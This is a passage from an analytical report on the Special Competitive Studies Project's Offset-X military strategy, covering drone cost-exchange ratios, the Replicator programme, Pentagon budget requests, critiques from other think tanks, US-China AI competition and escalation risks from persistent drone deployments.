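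### A $200 drone and a million-dollar missile

The case for cheap machines rests partly on the cost of stopping them. Lyons and colleagues write that a hobbyist's $200 quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, can become a precision weapon over a weekend. Suppose the defender shoots it down with an interceptor missile that costs $1 million, a round number chosen for illustration. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends divided by what the attacker spends:

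$1,000,000 ÷ $200 = 5,000

A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $200 quadcopter spends 5,000 times as much as the attacker, and firing two missiles to be safe doubles that ratio. Firing one missile at each of 1,000 drones would cost $1 billion, while the drones would have cost $200,000. The Senate's draft budget contains $32 billion for additional interceptors, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That would buy 32,000 missiles at $1 million each, and an attacker could use them up with $6.4 million worth of quadcopters.

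Real exchanges are less lopsided. A $200 quadcopter could not cross the Taiwan Strait. A drone with the range to do so might cost $50,000, again an illustrative figure, and a $1 million missile would then cost 20 times as much as its target. Defenders can also use guns or jammers, which cost far less per shot. Lynch and colleagues cite a finding that quadcopters in Ukraine survived only about three flights on average. And a $1 million missile is good value if it saves a warship. But a defender that can afford the missiles can still run out of them. When the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, fired missiles and drones in the Red Sea in October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney had to use its limited supply of interceptors or risk being hit.

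SCSP wants to "flip" this ratio so that China pays more in each exchange. But China, which Lyons and colleagues call the leading producer and exporter of drones, could also make the United States pay more by using drones to use up the interceptors that protect American ships and bases. If both sides had cheap drones and cheap defences against them, neither would gain much from the price difference, and the side that could build more, probably China, would have the advantage.

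SCSP proposes changing how the Pentagon buys equipment. Since the 1990s the Pentagon has bought equipment to last for decades, which SCSP calls a "stockpiling mindset". For drones and similar technology, SCSP proposes a "production mindset", in which the Pentagon would choose designs that factories can make quickly and cheaply, even if they perform less well. It would also pay for manufacturing capacity that could expand in a crisis. A large stock of drones would soon be out of date, while a factory could switch to the next model. SCSP would still keep stocks of critical weapons.

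Ukraine increased its drone output quickly, from almost none before the war to nearly two million in 2024, but this took more than two years. In SCSP's scenario, the American drones run out within days. Dynamic deterrence would also need a large fleet in place before any fighting began. SCSP does not say how many drones the United States should own at the start of a war or be able to build each month, so it is hard to judge whether its plan could keep up with China.

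The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on buying now. It finds that the war with Iran severely depleted American stocks of interceptors and guided weapons, and that replacing them will take years. It recommends using money Congress has already approved to buy cheap drones, sensors and munitions, and warns that waiting until a war starts would be too late. For a war in the next two years, this is the better advice, because slightly outdated drones are more useful than drones that haven't been built yet.

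### What changed between 2022 and 2025

SCSP's stated goal became more modest. In 2022 it wanted the United States to achieve and maintain military-technological superiority "over all potential adversaries". In 2025 it called supremacy "presently unrealistic" and presented an offset as a way to manage without it. Yet the 2025 report still promises to maintain "overmatch" and defends the innovation fund as necessary for keeping "military-technological superiority". The choice of goal affects the budget, because a force that only has to stop an invasion of Taiwan could be much smaller than one that has to stay ahead of every rival.

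SCSP became bolder on autonomous weapons. The 2022 report said it made no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It added that any military use of new technology should follow the laws of war. The 2025 report treats human-machine teaming as a step towards "machine-machine teaming", in which groups of drones would cooperate with "minimal, direct human control". Hundreds of aircraft might coordinate an attack among themselves, and robot submarines might hunt in groups.

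Lyons and colleagues want people to set strategy and supervise the machines, but they would leave some tactical decisions to AI, partly because of jamming. A drone that needs a person's approval for each attack cannot attack once it loses its link to that person, and SCSP expects the PLA to cut such links early in a war. SCSP wants units and machines that have lost contact to keep fighting within instructions set beforehand, but it does not specify which attacks would still need a person's approval.

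## How have the Pentagon and outside analysts responded?

SCSP rewrote Offset-X in 2025, three years after the original. In an annex to the new report, Lyons and colleagues assess what the Pentagon had done in that time on dispersed forces, human-machine teaming and software. They find some progress on each but call it slow and uneven. They don't assess the resilience proposal, SCSP's answer to system destruction warfare.

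### SCSP's own assessment

All the services now plan to spread out their forces. The Air Force wants to operate from scattered, basic airfields and sought more than $500 million for this in 2025. The Marine Corps is replacing heavy units with smaller ones and investing in long-range missiles and uncrewed boats. The Army is paying for long-range weapons too, but many of its programmes will not take full effect until the 2030s, after the years that worry SCSP most.

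Scattered units also have to share information across services. Since 2019 the Pentagon has tried to make this possible through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to link any service's sensors to any other's weapons. Lyons and colleagues, citing a 2025 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, write that the project lacks a central framework to guide each service's spending and measure the results. Six years after the project began, the Pentagon had no reliable way to tell whether the services' separate purchases would form one network.

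SCSP wanted the first human-machine teams ready by 2025. Each service instead plans to field them within about ten years. The most impressive result came from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used AI to find, rank and engage targets with roughly 1 per cent of the people it would normally need, but most American units have no comparable capability.

In 2020 the Pentagon created a faster way to buy and update software, but only 82 programmes had adopted it by March 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally endorsed it. Slow cybersecurity approvals, which SCSP had complained about in 2023, were still on its list of obstacles.

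SCSP has an incentive to conclude that its ideas were right and that the Pentagon needs to do more. The Replicator drone programme is a better test than SCSP's own assessment because it had a public target and a deadline.

### Hundreds of drones instead of thousands

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field within two years thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat. She wanted them to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) describes aims very close to those of Offset-X. Replicator was supposed to spread combat power across many machines, give the enemy more targets to find, and make it spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for Replicator over three years.

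The Pentagon's Replicator programme had fielded only hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. T. S. Allen, a former director of the programme, suggested that it had thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military policy, cites Wall Street Journal reporting on glitches and trouble making the new systems work together. A commentary in Defense One (2026) puts more blame on the lack of steady funding and of a permanent office to run the programme. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether the chosen drones can fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific and cope with the weather there.

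Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new equipment. If so, the drones on contract should arrive faster than the first ones did. The Pentagon never had enough cheap drones to find out whether they would deter China. The shortfall does suggest that SCSP was optimistic about supply, since its fictional war of 2027 begins with thousands of American drones already in place.

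### What the Pentagon took up in 2026

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In April 2026 the administration requested $54.6 billion for the group in fiscal 2027, up about 240-fold from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the whole request for drones and defences against them exceeded $70 billion.

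This is close in size to SCSP's proposal that the services spend a fifth of their procurement money on evolving technologies, which would be at most $82.6 billion if Congress approved everything. But SCSP wanted each service to change what it buys, while the administration wanted to give most of the money to one central group.

The group may never receive most of this money, because about $53 billion depends on the separate budget bill, according to Puresource News, a news aggregator. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said in November that Congress was out of time to pass that bill. Without it, the group would have about $1 billion, still more than four times its 2026 budget, plus anything Congress added through the regular process. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants to spend more on drones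 through that process. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that the Pentagon buys innovative technology too slowly and warns against relying on one-time payments.

The Pentagon has also moved towards an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had received deadlines for the next steps. The new command would have a narrower job than SCSP's Joint Warfare and Innovation Command, which would work out how all the services should fight together. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted SCSP's 20 per cent rule, 1 per cent innovation fund or Digital Command.

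Even where policy matches Offset-X, SCSP probably deserves little credit. The Army published its concept for dispersed operations in 2018 and the Marine Corps in 2021, before Offset-X existed. Officials said Replicator drew on lessons from Ukraine. Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser on its programme to buy cheap attack drones, said in Senate testimony that the programme stemmed from an instruction from the president and a memo Hegseth issued in July 2025, two months before SCSP's new report.

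SCSP tried to influence policy through its *Defense Paper Series 2025* (2025), which offered the Pentagon's strategy team advice from SCSP's senior advisers. One of them, Michael Brown, used to run the Defense Innovation Unit, which later managed Replicator. People like Brown may have carried ideas from SCSP to the Pentagon, or equally from the Pentagon to SCSP.

### Few independent reviews

Much of the writing that discusses Offset-X by name comes from SCSP's own circle. Schmidt and Work summarized it in *The Atlantic* in December 2022. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, and Luke Vannurden of SCSP wrote "Emerging 'Offset-X' Strategy Addresses Chinese Threat" for *National Defense Magazine* in 2023. SCSP's 2025 report lists Montgomery as a senior adviser and Vannurden as an author. Lynch and colleagues promoted their own report in *Breaking Defense* in June 2023. These articles help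 explain what SCSP wants, but they are not independent assessments. Montgomery and Vannurden do concede that the military would need many experiments and wargames to find out whether the proposed technologies worked.

James Holmes, who holds a chair in maritime strategy at the Naval War College, reviewed the strategy for 19FortyFive, a defence commentary site, in December 2022. He liked it and agreed with Schmidt and Work about America's strengths. But he wrote that earlier offsets had used technology against technology, which made it fairly easy to predict how a nuclear weapon or a guided bomb would affect the competition. Offset-X also relies on political and social openness, and Holmes asked what "concrete military deliverable" that openness would produce.

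SCSP has a good explanation of how some of its five strengths would help in a war. Allies provide bases, and junior officers who can act on their own can keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters. It is much less clear how an open society would help sink an invasion fleet.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, was more hostile. In an undated paper, it rejects what it sees as the assumption behind Offset-X, that technological superiority is "both decisive and attainable". It points out that Nazi Germany led in jets, missiles and tank design and still lost to larger Allied forces. It also expects swarms of cheap machines to make numbers more important again and reduce the value of better weapons.

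This last point is a weak criticism of Offset-X, because SCSP also wants large numbers of cheap machines. Stimson argues that the benefit of AI will depend on how military organizations use it, which is close to SCSP's reason for starting from American institutions. The two disagree more clearly about the goal. In 2022 SCSP promised superiority over every potential adversary, and Stimson had good reason to doubt that anyone could deliver it. Stimson also describes Schmidt as an AI investor. He could therefore gain from some of the spending SCSP recommends, though that does not show that his investments influenced the strategy.

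### Can the United States stay ahead in AI?

Stimson's best argument concerns how long a lead can last, and draws on the distinction between closed and open innovation made by Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security. Governments developed nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft in secret, and rivals took decades to catch up. Companies now develop AI and drones for ordinary customers, so the technology spreads quickly and other countries can adapt it for war.

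Later evidence has mostly supported this. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers of powerful AI systems that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months.

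Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. CSET notes that concern about the practice is growing in Washington. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American progress partly helps China, because each better model an American company releases gives Chinese developers better outputs to train on.

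SCSP faced this objection early, at an October 2022 forum where the moderator asked whether the United States had already lost its dominance in AI and cyber operations to China. Ylber Bajraktari repeated SCSP's view that any advantage from Offset-X would be temporary, according to a transcript from the Project for Media and National Security (2022) at George Washington University. Justin Lynch added that the plan did not depend on lasting dominance in AI. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari go further in their preface to the 2025 report, writing that many innovations no longer give anyone a long lead and that the side that adapts fastest will win.

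This is a reasonable reply, because a three-month lead in commercial AI is worth little to a military that needs years to put a model into service, and a country with slightly worse models could do better by using them sooner. But SCSP is now relying on the Pentagon to adopt technology quickly, which it does badly. Only 82 programmes adopted its faster software process in about five years, and Replicator missed its target by a wide margin. The PLA also has a large bureaucracy and may be just as slow, but SCSP has not shown that the PLA is slower.

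### How would better AI win a war?

Andrew Lohn of CSET accepts that AI may give some armies a large advantage but doubts that this is enough. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), he discusses AI competition in general, including business and diplomacy. He separates steps that people often treat as one. A country has to develop good AI, deploy it, and use it to gain a specific advantage over an opponent. It also needs a theory of victory, which explains how that advantage leads to success despite the opponent's efforts to prevent it.

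Suppose AI lets American forces locate Chinese landing ships an hour earlier. The extra hour helps only if a unit within range still has anti-ship missiles and the PLA has not fooled the sensors with decoys. Even if the missiles sink the ships, China could continue the war with a blockade. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but thinks shortages elsewhere and enemy countermeasures will limit how often. He adds that the lead in AI may be too small and brief to matter much.

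James Hasik (2018), then at the National Defense University, had applied a similar test to the Third Offset. He wrote that a good strategy needs an economical theory of victory, and that working one out takes deeper thought.

SCSP agrees that theories of victory matter. In 2022 its defence panel concluded that China had a plausible one for beating the United States. SCSP's own theory is less clear. In its 2025 concept, SCSP promises advantages in information, decisions and destructive power, but in Lohn's scheme the last step is still missing. SCSP comes closest to supplying it when it argues that American factories could keep replacing lost drones and missiles, so China would see that it could not win a long war of attrition. That is a theory of victory, but China has a larger drone industry and could apply the same theory to the United States.

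Lohn also distinguishes dominance, in which the stronger side imposes its will, from denial, in which a country stops an opponent from achieving its aims. Stopping a landing on Taiwan would be denial. Offset-X mostly describes denial but sometimes promises dominance.

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) gives more specific advice. It recommends using AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which means letting junior commanders decide how to carry out an order. Offset-X contains much of this, so the study gives some independent support to SCSP's choice of methods, though it does not test whether they would save Taiwan.

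### Drones close to Chinese forces

Dynamic deterrence would put many more American machines near Chinese ships and aircraft every day, and each encounter could go wrong. If one encounter in 10,000 ended in a collision, a seizure or a shooting, there would be one such incident about every 14 years with two encounters a day, but about seven a year with 200 a day. These figures are only illustrative, but a large permanent presence is riskier than occasional patrols because it creates more encounters, even if every drone behaves as well as a crewed ship.

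Most of these incidents would not start a war. Nobody dies when China shoots down a drone, so Washington could ignore it. But China might attack drones more readily for the same reason. If the United States kept ignoring the attacks, its drones would do little to reassure allies, and if it retaliated, people might die in the next exchange.

Lyons and colleagues accept this risk because they expect planners and engineers to learn from daily contact with the PLA. Such learning is valuable, particularly because the Pentagon changes slowly in peacetime, but they do not estimate the risk.

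They also do not discuss how the plan would work in a crisis. In the preface to the 2025 report, Schmidt and Bajraktari warn that forces that cannot hide have more reason to strike first. SCSP nevertheless wants to send more drones towards Chinese forces when tension rises. Chinese commanders would have to decide whether the extra drones were a warning or the start of an attack. In SCSP's story of 2027, distracted officials in Washington face the same question about Chinese exercises and get it wrong, even though American commanders had warned them that the exercises were rehearsals.
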